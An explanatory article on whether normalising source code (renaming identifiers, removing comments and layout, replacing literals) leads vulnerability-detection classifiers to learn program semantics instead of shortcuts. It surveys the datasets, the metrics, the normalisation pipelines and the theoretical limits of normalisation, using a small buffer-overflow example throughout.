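# Does Normalising Source Code Make Classifiers Learn Program Semantics?

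## Code classifiers, program semantics and shortcuts

A code classifier is a program that sorts source code into categories. Security researchers build such classifiers to find exploitable flaws, recognise malicious software and identify who wrote a piece of code. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. They can reach high scores by relying on variable names, comments or spacing that happen to correlate with the labels in those examples. A common remedy is *normalisation*, which uses fixed rules to rewrite the code into a standard form before the model reads it, for instance by renaming every variable and deleting every comment. The hope is that a model without access to such features will have to learn what the program does.

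A code classifier can have high accuracy and still miss most vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained CodeBERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of code, on one collection of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions and tested it on another. It classified 97.0% of the test functions correctly. But only 695 of the 25,911 test functions are vulnerable, so a rule that always answers "not vulnerable" would get 97.3%. The test set also included repaired versions of 564 of the vulnerable functions, and CodeBERT flagged only about 13 of those 564 as vulnerable.

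### Text, structure and semantics

A short function in the language C shows what a classifier has to work with.

```c
/* keep the caller's name for the log */
int save_name(const char *input, unsigned len) {
    char name[32];
    if (len > 64)
        return -1;
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    return log_name(name, len);
}
```

The function copies `len` bytes into `name`, a 32-byte array. The check rejects only lengths above 64, so any length from 33 to 64 writes past the end of the array. This buffer overflow may let an attacker corrupt the program's memory. Changing `64` to `32` fixes it.

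A compiler first splits the text into *tokens*, the smallest units of the language, such as `if`, `(`, `len` and `64`. Language models also read code as tokens, though they often split a long name into several. An *identifier* is a name, such as `save_name`, `len` or `memcpy`. A *literal* is a value written directly in the code, such as `32` or `64`. The first line is a *comment*, which the compiler discards. A programmer could rename `len` to `n`, delete the comment and put everything on one line, and the compiled program would behave as before. Features that can change in this way are *surface cues*, and edits that change the text but not the behaviour are *semantics-preserving transformations*. The literal `64` is not a surface cue, because the flaw is in that value.

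Tokens also form structures. The *syntax tree* records how they nest, so the `if` statement is a node with two children, the comparison and the `return -1`. *Control flow* is the order in which statements can run. Here it forks at the comparison, with one path leading to `return -1` and the other to `memcpy`. *Data flow* is the path values take from where they arise to where the program uses them, as when `len` passes from the parameter list into the comparison and then into `memcpy`.

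*Program semantics* means what a function does when it runs, that is, which value it returns and what it writes to memory for each possible input. Researchers often conflate structure with semantics. In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) merged a function's syntax tree, control flow, data flow and token order into one graph, trained a neural network on such graphs, and described the result as learning "comprehensive program semantics". The example shows why that description is too strong. Replacing `64` with `32` removes the flaw but changes only one leaf of the tree and none of the control-flow or data-flow edges. Conversely, moving the copy inside `if (len <= 64)` and the `return -1` into an `else` branch changes the tree but leaves the behaviour, including the overflow, the same.

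Structure is still useful evidence about behaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work with hand-written patterns, where syntax trees alone caught only insecure arguments. Adding control flow also caught resource leaks and some cases where a program uses memory after releasing it, and all three structures together could describe most types of flaw. But reading structure does not mean that a model has learned semantics. Surface cues also remain available, since each node in Devign's graph carries the source text it covers, including names. Even a model that read structure perfectly would have to approximate, because a detector that works for every program is generally unattainable, as Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*.

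### How a code classifier learns

A classifier for flaws takes a function $x$ and computes a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the function is flawed. Above some threshold it raises an alarm. Training starts from $n$ functions with known labels, $y_i = 1$ for a flawed function and $y_i = 0$ for a sound one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the average penalty

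$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log s(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-s(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty is large when the model is confident and wrong. The formula has no terms for buffers, lengths or attackers, so the model can lower the penalty by using any feature of the text that correlates with the label, whatever the reason for the correlation.

Developers use language models to detect flawed functions in two ways. *Fine-tuning* takes a model already trained on a large body of code, for example by filling in hidden tokens, adds a small output layer for the two classes, and continues training on the labelled functions. *Prompting* asks a general-purpose model in plain words whether a function contains a flaw, without changing the model's parameters. A fine-tuned model learns the patterns in one dataset, while a prompted model is given data from it only at test time, apart from any examples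 in the prompt. Developers can therefore normalise the training data, the test data or both when they fine-tune a model, but only the prompt when they use prompting.

On the PrimeVul dataset, Weissberg and colleagues measured an F1 score (defined below) of 20.7% for the best fine-tuned model, UniXcoder, 5.3% for the general-purpose GPT-4o and 4.4% for random guessing. UniXcoder may lead because it learned to recognise flaws or because it learned patterns in how PrimeVul was compiled, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. Newer prompted models err by flagging too much code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven of them on 1,000 flawed functions and the repaired version of each. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs and judged both correctly in 11%. Grok 4.3 did best, judging both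 correctly in 25%.

### The task, its datasets and its measures

Most of the evidence on normalisation comes from *function-level vulnerability detection*, the task of deciding from the text of one function whether it contains a security flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that 88% define the problem this way. They also doubt that one function usually contains enough information to decide. For example, `save_name` is harmless if no caller ever passes a length above 32.

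Labels for real code mostly come from version histories. A commit is a recorded change to a project's code. Collectors look for commits that fix a security flaw, label the old version of each changed function as flawed, and label the new version and the untouched functions as sound. Five collections recur in the literature:

- SARD and the related Juliet suite contain synthetic test cases, which their makers built from known flaw patterns in order to evaluate analysis tools.
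- Devign draws on four C projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. Security specialists judged the commits by hand, at a cost of about 600 hours. The public part covers QEMU and FFmpeg, and 47.9% of its functions carry the label "flawed".
- BigVul, by the count in *StagedVulBERT* (2024), holds 188,636 functions from 348 open-source projects, 10,900 of them flawed.
- DiverseVul, by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, holds 18,945 flawed and 330,492 sound functions from 797 projects.
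- PrimeVul, by Ding and colleagues, merges BigVul, DiverseVul and two other collections under stricter labelling rules and removes duplicates. It holds 6,968 flawed and 228,800 sound functions, and its test set contains only the most recent commits.

The labels are less reliable than the datasets' sizes suggest. Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions labelled as flawed from each of three datasets and could confirm a flaw in 39% for BigVul, 47% for Devign and 65% for DiverseVul. Ding and colleagues report lower figures for these datasets (25%, 24% and 60%), and 86% or 92% for PrimeVul, depending on the labelling rule. Commits that fix a flaw also tidy up spacing, add comments and adjust neighbouring functions. The labelling rule marks all the changed functions as flawed, so the label often means only that a security fix touched the function.

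Accuracy is the share of functions that a classifier labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on flawed functions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a classifier that gives every function the same label scores 50% however rare flaws are. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are actually flawed) and recall (the share of flawed functions that are flagged). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

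Researchers in this field report F1 more than any other metric, but the score a trivial rule can reach depends on the share of flawed functions in the data. A rule that flags every function gets an F1 of 67% where half the functions are flawed, about 65% on Devign, and about 5% on PrimeVul's test set. The best published F1 on Devign that Risse and colleagues found is 67.9%, only about three points above that rule's score. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 rose and fell with how often a model flagged both versions of a function (rank correlation +0.86) and had almost no relation to how often it judged both correctly (+0.16). AUC avoids the choice of threshold but doesn't show what share of a detector's alarms would be false. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that, with one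 flaw per hundred sound functions, a detector that catches 99% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound code produces about as many false alarms as true ones.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position rather than shape. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the reason for the label, so it fails on data collected differently. Shortcuts also work on a test set drawn in the same way as the training set, so exposing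 them takes an *out-of-distribution test*, on data from another source.

Shortcuts arise easily when the two classes come from different places. Arp and colleagues trained detectors of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets. For one detector, the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, that detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

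Vulnerability datasets have the same weakness at the project level. In the full Devign collection, 68% of the Linux functions and 32% of the Wireshark functions are flawed. Predicting the majority label of each function's project would be right on 63% of all functions, against 53% for always predicting "sound". Identifiers reveal the project, since kernel and Wireshark developers follow different naming habits. Chen and colleagues found that F1 fell from 49% on projects seen in training to 9.4% on unseen ones. They call the cause unclear and suggest project-specific coding idioms as one possibility.

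The way a dataset is built can also introduce shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues noted that the code in some synthetic datasets contains the words "good" and "bad". Length also correlates with the label. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted PrimeVul's training functions by length into five groups of roughly equal size and found that 0.27% of the shortest group are flawed, against 9.38% of the longest. Careless splitting adds to the problem. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which introduces the VulSpot dataset, reports that under a random split 57% of the flawed test functions have a near-duplicate in the training data.

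Risse and colleagues tested how well a classifier can perform using such regularities alone. They trained a simple one only on how many times each word occurs in a function, ignoring order and structure. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published system. An F1 of 86% on BigVul is therefore no evidence of understanding code, although, as they acknowledge, the result does not prove that the published system relied on the same regularities.

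Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Placing braces on their own line has no bearing on whether a function is flawed, but it is the kind of feature an authorship classifier should learn.

### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis behind normalisation is that a model without surface cues must learn program semantics, because nothing else could lower the training penalty. This requires three conditions. First, the rewriting must remove every shortcut, including those that nobody has noticed. Second, the remaining text must contain the reason for the label. It does not if the rules replace both `32` and `64` in `save_name` with the same placeholder, or if the flaw depends on the caller. Third, training must lead the model to use that reason rather than an easier regularity that survived the rewriting. Length is one candidate for such a *residual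 cue*. Bian and colleagues found that ranking PrimeVul's functions by length alone gives an AUC comparable to that of a fine-tuned CodeBERT.

Normalisation can make a classifier *invariant* to renaming, which looks like semantic understanding. If the rules turn every renamed version of a function into the same text, the model receives the same input each time and must give the same output. This invariance comes from the rewriting step. A classifier that flagged every function above 300 tokens would also be invariant to renaming, provided that it counted tokens after the rewriting.

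The weak form of the claim is that normalisation removes some shortcuts, so models transfer better to code from other sources. Spacing habits are a favourable case because reformatting the code erases them. Testing the same model on out-of-distribution code, with and without normalisation, measures the gain. Normalisation can also make transfer worse, because names sometimes help the model classify code correctly. For example, a rule that renamed `memcpy` along with everything else would hide the operation that overflows a buffer.

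## How code is normalised, step by step

A normaliser, the program that does the rewriting, usually performs five operations on C code: deleting comments, standardising the layout, renaming identifiers, replacing strings and replacing numbers. The function below is a longer version of `save_name` with the same overflow. It adds a second comment, an error message and the type `u32`, the Linux kernel's short name for an unsigned 32-bit integer.

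```c
/* keep the caller's name for the log */
int save_name(const char *input, u32 len)
{
    char name[32];      // FIXME: too small?
    if (len > 64) {
        log_error("name too long");
        return -1;
    }
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    return log_name(name, len);
}
```

A *lexer* splits this text into tokens and can tell a name from a number or a comment. A *parser* builds the syntax tree, which a tool can use to match each name's declaration to its later uses. A lexer can also handle fragments and broken code, which a parser may reject. A *minifier*, which web developers use to shrink JavaScript files, combines several of the operations. It deletes comments and spare whitespace and shortens local names.

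### Comments and layout

A lexer can delete comments reliably, but a plain text search would mistake the `//` inside a string such as `"http://example.org"` for the start of a comment. *Supersonic* (Chen, Fang and Monperrus, 2023), a system that learns to speed up C and C++ programs, removes comments with the GNU C compiler. It uses the command `gcc -fpreprocessed -dD -E -P`, which makes the compiler stop after the stage that removes comments and leave macros unexpanded.

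```c
int save_name(const char *input, u32 len)
{
    char name[32];
    if (len > 64) {
        log_error("name too long");
        return -1;
    }
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    return log_name(name, len);
}
```

Removing the comment also removes the word `FIXME`, which might correlate with the label. In the synthetic Juliet suite, comments reveal the label because they contain the words `FLAW` and `FIX`, so the pipeline in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) strips them before training.

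Some pipelines delete more than comments at this point. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) also strips its source-text input of preprocessor directives, such as `#include` and `#define`, on the ground that they, like comments, do not affect behaviour. But directives do affect behaviour, and a line such as `#define MAX_NAME 64` can contain the value that causes an overflow. The `-dD` option in the compiler command above keeps such definitions.

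The next step standardises spacing, indentation, line breaks and the position of braces. The *Supersonic* pipeline runs clang-format, a formatting tool, with the option `-style=llvm`:

```c
int save_name(const char *input, u32 len) {
  char name[32];
  if (len > 64) {
    log_error("name too long");
    return -1;
  }
  memcpy(name, input, len);
  return log_name(name, len);
}
```

Formatting removes most of a programmer's layout habits, but not all. By default, the tool keeps the programmer's single blank lines and optional braces around single statements. It also breaks lines at 80 columns, so the line breaks depend on the length of the names. If a pipeline formats before renaming, two copies of a function that differ only in their names can therefore end up as different texts. Formatting last avoids this. The order makes no difference for `save_name`, because none of its lines come near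 the limit.

Pipelines that give the model only a list of tokens need no formatter, because the lexer discards whitespace. In Python, where indentation marks blocks, a normaliser can instead reprint the code from its syntax tree, which gives all programs a consistent layout.

### Names

Renaming replaces identifiers with placeholders. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018), an early neural flaw detector, renames the programmer's own variables to `VAR1`, `VAR2` and so on, and their own functions to `FUN1`, `FUN2` and so on. The numbering restarts in each snippet, so `VAR1` has no fixed meaning across the dataset.

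```c
int FUN1(const char *VAR1, u32 VAR2) {
  char VAR3[32];
  if (VAR2 > 64) {
    FUN2("name too long");
    return -1;
  }
  memcpy(VAR3, VAR1, VAR2);
  return FUN3(VAR3, VAR2);
}
```

Normalisation has removed most of the naming habits that would reveal the project. It has also removed the names `len` and `log_error`, which showed what the value and the call were for. The flaw is still visible because `VAR3` holds 32 bytes and the check on `VAR2` allows 64.

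`memcpy` keeps its name because it is a library function. The text of a single function doesn't show whether `log_error` belongs to the project or to a library, so the tool needs a list of library functions. Li and colleagues use 6,045 calls from the standard library, Windows and the Linux kernel. A longer list preserves more information about what the code does, but also more about where the code comes from, since ordinary applications do not call the kernel's internal functions.

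Type names pose the same problem. The `u32` left in the text above hints at kernel code. In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, Russell and colleagues (2018) built a lexer that maps `u32`, `uint32_t`, `UINT32`, `uint32` and `DWORD` to one token. All five mean an unsigned 32-bit integer, but they expected a network to learn different meanings for the names from the kinds of code they appear in.

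Whether to rename top-level functions depends on the dataset. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), which studies whether language models recognise their own Python code, keeps top-level names because the benchmark's tests call the functions by name. In Juliet, function names include the flaw's catalogue number and the word `bad`, so a classifier could read the label from the name. The 2026 Juliet pipeline replaces them with neutral names using ast-grep, a search-and-replace tool that works on the syntax tree.

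The placeholders can also vary in how much information they carry. For *Shallow or Deep?*, Mazuera-Rozo, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues (2021) wrote their own lexer and produced five versions of every function, called R0 to R4. Their rules would give the following for three lines of `save_name`.

| Version | `if (len > 64)` | `return -1;` | `memcpy(name, input, len);` |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: one token for names, one for literals | `if (Identif > Literal)` | `return -Literal;` | `Identif(Identif, Identif, Identif);` |
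| R1: tokens show the kind of name or literal | `if (Parm > IntegerLiteral)` | `return -IntegerLiteral;` | `Function(Var, Parm, Parm);` |
| R2: R1, but one-digit numbers stay | `if (Parm > IntegerLiteral)` | `return -1;` | `Function(Var, Parm, Parm);` |
| R3: R1 with numbered names | `if (Parm2 > IntegerLiteral)` | `return -IntegerLiteral;` | `Function3(Var1, Parm1, Parm2);` |
| R4: R2 with numbered names | `if (Parm2 > IntegerLiteral)` | `return -1;` | `Function3(Var1, Parm1, Parm2);` |

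When names are not numbered, a model cannot follow a value through the function. In R0, R1 and R2, a function that tests `num1 > num2` produces the same text as one that tests `num2 > num1`, although they do opposite things. Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues added the numbering so that a model could see when two lines use the same variable. But these rules turn `memcpy` into an anonymous function in every version, which hides the memory copy.

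### Strings and numbers

A lexer can replace literals without any knowledge of the program's structure. Replacing each string with `STR` changes one line of the example.

```c
int FUN1(const char *VAR1, u32 VAR2) {
  char VAR3[32];
  if (VAR2 > 64) {
    FUN2(STR);
    return -1;
  }
  memcpy(VAR3, VAR1, VAR2);
  return FUN3(VAR3, VAR2);
}
```

Error messages often contain the project or function name, so replacing strings with a placeholder removes a cue that renaming leaves in place. It can also hide the flaw. In C, `scanf("%s", buf)` reads a word of any length into `buf`, while `scanf("%31s", buf)` stops after 31 characters. Only the first can overflow a 32-byte array, yet both become `scanf(STR, VAR1)`. Strings also need care because, as Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues point out, they can represent permissions, access rules and file paths.

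Replacing numbers completes the pipeline:

```c
int FUN1(const char *VAR1, u32 VAR2) {
  char VAR3[NUM];
  if (VAR2 > NUM) {
    FUN2(STR);
    return -NUM;
  }
  memcpy(VAR3, VAR1, VAR2);
  return FUN3(VAR3, VAR2);
}
```

The repaired function, which had `32` in the check, now has exactly this text too, so no classifier can tell the two apart. A classifier can use constants as shortcuts, for example when one project uses the same odd buffer size throughout, but in this function the constants are the only evidence of the flaw.

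Russell and colleagues split integers into digits, so that `64` reaches the model as `6` and `4`. The lexer in *Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (2018) does the same. Seas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), whose paper has the same title as Russell and colleagues' *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, replace every number with the same token. In R2 and R4, Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues keep only one-digit integers, although they note that integers set buffer sizes, limits and offsets. This keeps the `1` in `return -1` but removes both `32` and `64`.

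How much useful information this removes depends on the flaw. Seas and colleagues describe a Linux kernel function that copied `strlen(key) + 1` bytes, the length of the input, into a fixed-size buffer. The repair uses `sizeof` to limit the copy to the size of the destination. Their lexer gives `sizeof` its own token because it is a C keyword, so the repair is still visible after every number has been removed.

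### Pipelines from 2016 to 2026

Early placeholder schemes were meant to limit the vocabulary, because neural networks of that period needed a fixed list of known tokens and programmers invent names without limit. In *Learning Python Code Suggestion with a Sparse Pointer Network*, Bhoopchand, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016) trained a model to suggest the next token to a programmer, and their training files contained 2.3 million distinct tokens. Russell and colleagues cut the vocabulary for C and C++ to 156 tokens, and Seas and colleagues cut it to 91. The Java pipeline in *Automatic feature learning for vulnerability prediction* (2017) removes the values of literals and replaces only rare names. Reducing the vocabulary also removes surface cues, but the two aims can conflict. Replacing only rare names shrinks the vocabulary but keeps the common names, which a model can most easily associate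 with a label.

| Pipeline | Names | Strings and numbers | Left as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhoopchand and colleagues, Python | kind of name plus a random number, such as `arg1633` | one token for numbers | names from external libraries |
| *Automatic feature learning for vulnerability prediction*, Java | one token for rare names | one token for strings, one for numbers | common names |
| Li and colleagues, C and C++ | `VAR1`, `FUN1`, numbered per snippet | no replacement | library calls |
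| Russell and colleagues, C and C++ | one token, plus shared tokens for common types and library calls | one token for strings, digits for integers | keywords and operators |
| Seas and colleagues, C | one token | one token for numbers | selected calls such as `strcpy` and `memcpy` |
| Barkhordar and Thapa, Python | `v0`, `v1` for local variables, parameters and nested functions | no replacement | top-level, imported, built-in and attribute names |
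| *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, C and C++, structural input | none left | none left | node types and the shape of the syntax tree |

Normalisation practice still varies. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes a detector whose token features include raw literals, and lists as future work a test with comments removed and numbers and strings replaced by placeholders.

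Barkhordar and Thapa's normaliser parses Python code into a syntax tree, deletes comments, type annotations and docstrings, renames the local names and prints the tree back as text. Docstrings, the descriptions at the head of a function, need a separate rule because Python treats them as strings, not comments. The rewritten programs pass and fail the same tests as the originals. Four of the 3,084 solutions do not parse, so the normaliser removes only their comments and docstrings.

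The first version of the normaliser failed to rename nested functions and the parameters of lambdas, which are small unnamed functions. In `sorted(rows, key=lambda item: item[1])`, for example, it would leave `item` unchanged. The next version broke import statements inside function bodies. After each fix, the researchers repeated the model judgments whose code had changed, 309 of 4,111 the first time and 58 of 5,396 the second. Running the code cannot reveal a leftover name, because the program still works. A better check is to rename the variables of many test functions at random, normalise both the original and renamed versions, and check that the results match.

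### What normalisation guarantees

That check tests the one property that a normaliser can offer with certainty. Let $n$ be the normaliser, $x$ a piece of code, and $T$ a set of edits that each turn one program text into another. Suppose that

$$n(t(x)) = n(x)\qquad\text{for every edit } t \text{ in } T \text{ and every } x.$$

If an edit $t$ leaves the normalised code unchanged, so that $n(t(x)) = n(x)$ for every program $x$, then every classifier $c$ that reads normalised code satisfies $c(n(t(x))) = c(n(x))$, because it receives the same input both times. The result extends to any sequence of such edits, since $n(t_2(t_1(x))) = n(t_1(x)) = n(x)$. The argument assumes only that $c$ gives the same output for the same input, so it also holds for an untrained network. For a language model that samples its answers, it holds for the probability of each answer.

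Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) describe the same idea with a graph in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. Each program is a point, and a line joins two programs if an edit in $T$ turns one into the other. Programs connected by a chain of lines form a cluster. A classifier withstands the edits exactly when it gives the same answer for every program in a cluster, and a normaliser achieves this by replacing every program with one fixed member of its cluster. Wang and colleagues train the classifier on these replacements and apply the same replacement before each prediction.

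Small design choices determine whether a real normaliser meets the condition. Bhoopchand and colleagues put random numbers in their placeholders, which breaks the condition because two runs on the same file can produce different texts. Numbering names in order of appearance avoids this. A lexer that gives every `i` the same placeholder also fails if a function declares one `i` in an outer block and another in an inner block. Renaming the inner one to `j` adds a second placeholder to the normalised text without changing the program's behaviour. A parser can avoid this by distinguishing the two variables.

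The guarantee covers only the edits in $T$. If $n$ gives two programs different texts, some classifier will treat them differently. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, tested models against eight edits that preserve behaviour. Three rename fields, local variables or parameters. The other five add dead code, insert print statements, rewrite `true` and `false`, unroll a loop or wrap code in an error handler. Renaming undoes none of these five. In one example, a network that predicts a Java method's name from its body changed its answer from the correct `indexOfTarget` to `search` when the method contained extra logging statements.

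The condition also does not require the edits in $T$ to preserve behaviour. The full pipeline above makes every classifier invariant to replacing `64` with `32` in `save_name`, even though only one of the two versions is flawed. Wang and colleagues point out that a normaliser that turned every program into the same empty text would give perfect invariance but no information.

They also derive a ceiling on accuracy. A classifier that must give one answer per cluster does best by choosing each cluster's most common label $l$, which yields

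$$\sum_{C}\;\max_{l}\;\sum_{x\in C}\Pr(x)\,\Pr(y=l\mid x),$$

where $C$ runs over the clusters and $y$ is the true label. Adding an edit to $T$ can merge two clusters. The ceiling then stays the same if both had the same most common label and falls otherwise. If a cluster contains only the flawed and the repaired `save_name`, and the two are equally common, the best possible accuracy on it is 50%.

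Data from Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues suggest that such collisions are common enough to matter. They collected functions from GitHub before and after a fix, then discarded duplicates and any functions whose normalised text appeared with both labels. Their most detailed version, R4, left 173,498 functions. The coarsest, R0, left 164,919, which is 8,579 fewer, because it uses unnumbered names and uniform literals.

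Extending $T$ beyond renaming is possible but laborious. Wang and colleagues note that the number of variants in a cluster can grow exponentially with the number of edits, so their tool FastNorm applies rewriting rules until none fits, rather than searching for an exact standard form. The rules turn `for` loops into `while` loops, split compound conditions, replace type aliases with the original types, and delete unused variables and functions. Each rule lowers a count, such as the number of `for` loops, so the process eventually ends. The result is close to the exact standard form but may differ from it, which weakens the guarantee.

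They built FastNorm to recognise authors, and some of its rules would not suit finding flaws. One rule turns every integer type into `long long`, which is usually 64 bits wide. This rarely matters in a contest program, but a sum that overflows a 32-bit integer often fits into 64 bits, so the rule would fix some flaws before the code reached the classifier. FastNorm also leaves variable and function names alone, partly because they help identify who wrote the code.

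A network can be designed to be invariant to renaming, with no need to rewrite the code. The model in *Names Don't Matter* (2026) runs a parallel computation for each interchangeable name, uses the same parameters in all of them, and combines them only by averaging. Renaming therefore changes only the order of the computations. As with a normaliser, the guarantee covers only renaming.

### Why no normaliser can recognise every equivalent program

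An ideal normaliser would give two programs the same text exactly when they behave the same. No such normaliser can exist for a general-purpose programming language. If it did, an algorithm could decide whether any two programs are equivalent by normalising both and comparing the results, and no algorithm can do that for all programs.

The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question whether a given program $P$ ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it in every case. Consider two functions in an idealised C with unlimited integers and memory:

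```c
int f(unsigned k) { return 0; }
int g(unsigned k) { return stops_within(k); }
```

Here `stops_within(k)` simulates the first `k` steps of $P$ on its input and returns 1 if $P$ has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. Both functions always finish. They are equivalent exactly when $P$ never stops, so a general test for equivalence would solve the halting problem. On a real computer with finite memory, equivalence is decidable in principle, but only by a search far too large to carry out.

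*Algorithmically Presented Numbers and Canonical Representations in Cryptographic Protocols* (2026) makes the same argument for programs that compute real numbers. A standard form cannot have all three of these properties: it accepts every valid program, gives the same code to programs with the same value, and gives different codes to programs with different values. Code normalisers must also give up at least one. Renaming gives up the second, because many equivalent programs still have different texts. Replacing numbers gives up the third, because the flawed and the repaired `save_name` become identical.

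Differences in variable names alone are tractable to remove. *A simple formalization of alpha-equivalence* (2025) gives a short recursive procedure for the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language of functions, that decides whether two expressions differ only in the names of their bound variables, and proves it correct. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) also treats variable names as the easiest superficial difference to remove, but adds that the set of superficial changes is usually infinite. The algorithm in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) rebuilds a program in standard form and numbers the variables in the order it meets their definitions, so simply reordering those definitions can produce a different form.

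### A shortcut that renaming cannot touch

In an invented example, a collection contains 1,000 flawed and 1,000 clean functions, and 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the clean ones are longer than 40 lines. A simple rule labels any function longer than 40 lines as flawed.

| | Flawed | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 40 lines | 800 | 300 |
| 40 lines or shorter | 200 | 700 |

The rule correctly classifies 800 flawed and 700 clean functions out of 2,000, for an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 76%. Renaming every variable and function while keeping the line breaks doesn't change any function's length, so the rule gives the same 2,000 answers. It is therefore invariant to renaming, even though it uses no program semantics.

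Training would favour this rule because it lowers the average penalty. A model that uses only the fact that the two classes are equally large gives every function a score of 0.5, and its average penalty under the training formula given earlier is 0.69. A model that also uses length can give long functions a score of 0.73 (800 out of 1,100) and short ones 0.22 (200 out of 900), which lowers the penalty to 0.56. Removing the names does not reduce this gain, because the rule does not use them.

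Suppose further that a word typical of one project's naming style appears in 95% of the flawed functions and 15% of the clean ones. Before normalisation, a model can reach 90% by looking for that word. Renaming removes the word, and a model trained on the renamed code uses length instead and scores 75%. The remaining 25 points above chance all come from length, though a researcher might attribute the lost 15 points to names and these 25 to understanding of the code. On another project, where half of the functions in each class exceed 40 lines, the model scores 50%, with or without renaming.

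## Removing names, comments and layout only at test time

The cheapest way to find out whether a classifier depends on surface cues is to leave the model alone and rewrite only the code that it has to judge. Researchers train a model on ordinary code, or take one that somebody else has trained, and measure its score on a test set. They then normalise the same test set and measure the score again. With $c$ for the trained model, $D$ for the test set, $n$ for the normaliser and $S$ for the score, the result is the drop

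$$\Delta = S(c, D) - S(c, n(D)).$$

The experiment needs no retraining, so it also works for language models that outsiders can only prompt. A normaliser guarantees invariance only when the classifier receives normalised code both times. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because the model receives `len` the first time and `VAR2` the second, and its training data may not have contained any placeholders.

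A large drop in performance suggests that the model relied on whatever the normaliser removed. This inference assumes that the model can otherwise process the rewritten code as well as ordinary code, which is much safer to assume in some experiments than in others.

### Names and comments that contain the label

The inference is safest on synthetic test suites, where a name can be the label. The US National Security Agency built Juliet, one such suite, to compare static analysers, which search code for flaws without running it. According to NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), the suite then held 61,387 test cases, most of them generated automatically from templates. Each case contains one deliberate flaw and usually some sound code that does a similar job. The agency chose artificial code because evaluators can locate every flaw in it, which is hard in real software.

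Juliet's variable names can give away the label, as can its function names and comments. *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Germano, Vieira and colleagues) reproduces a file in which the flawed function uses a 50-character array called `dataBadBuffer` and the sound version uses a 100-character array called `dataGoodBuffer`. A static analyser with fixed rules ignores these words, but a neural network trained on the text can reduce its training loss to almost zero by using them, without learning anything about buffers. Real projects don't label their flaws this way, so deleting the words removes no evidence that a detector could use elsewhere.

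The cleaning has to remove words that reveal the label, such as "good" and "bad", wherever they occur. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes replacing function names that contain either word with random names, replacing namespace names with a fixed string, and removing the flaw's catalogue number and any "good" or "bad" in variables and print statements. Compiling the code isn't enough. In *ROMEO*, Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner (2021) compiled Juliet to machine code, which discards the comments, but the compiled files still contained function names ending in `good` or `bad`. They replaced each local name with a random label between `lc000` and `lc999` and kept names such as `memcpy`.

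Germano and colleagues renamed the telltale functions and variables, deleted the comments, and then found two more patterns. Functions declared `static void` appear in 99.7% of the sound files and 8.3% of the flawed ones. A short function that only calls other renamed functions, one after another, appears in 99.6% of the sound files and 0.01% of the flawed ones. When they trained CodeBERT on files that still had both patterns and tested it on files without them, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 63.0%. The model still flagged 99.6% of the flawed files, but only 54.7% of the files it flagged were flawed. It had learned to recognise sound files by the two patterns, so it flagged most files that lacked them.

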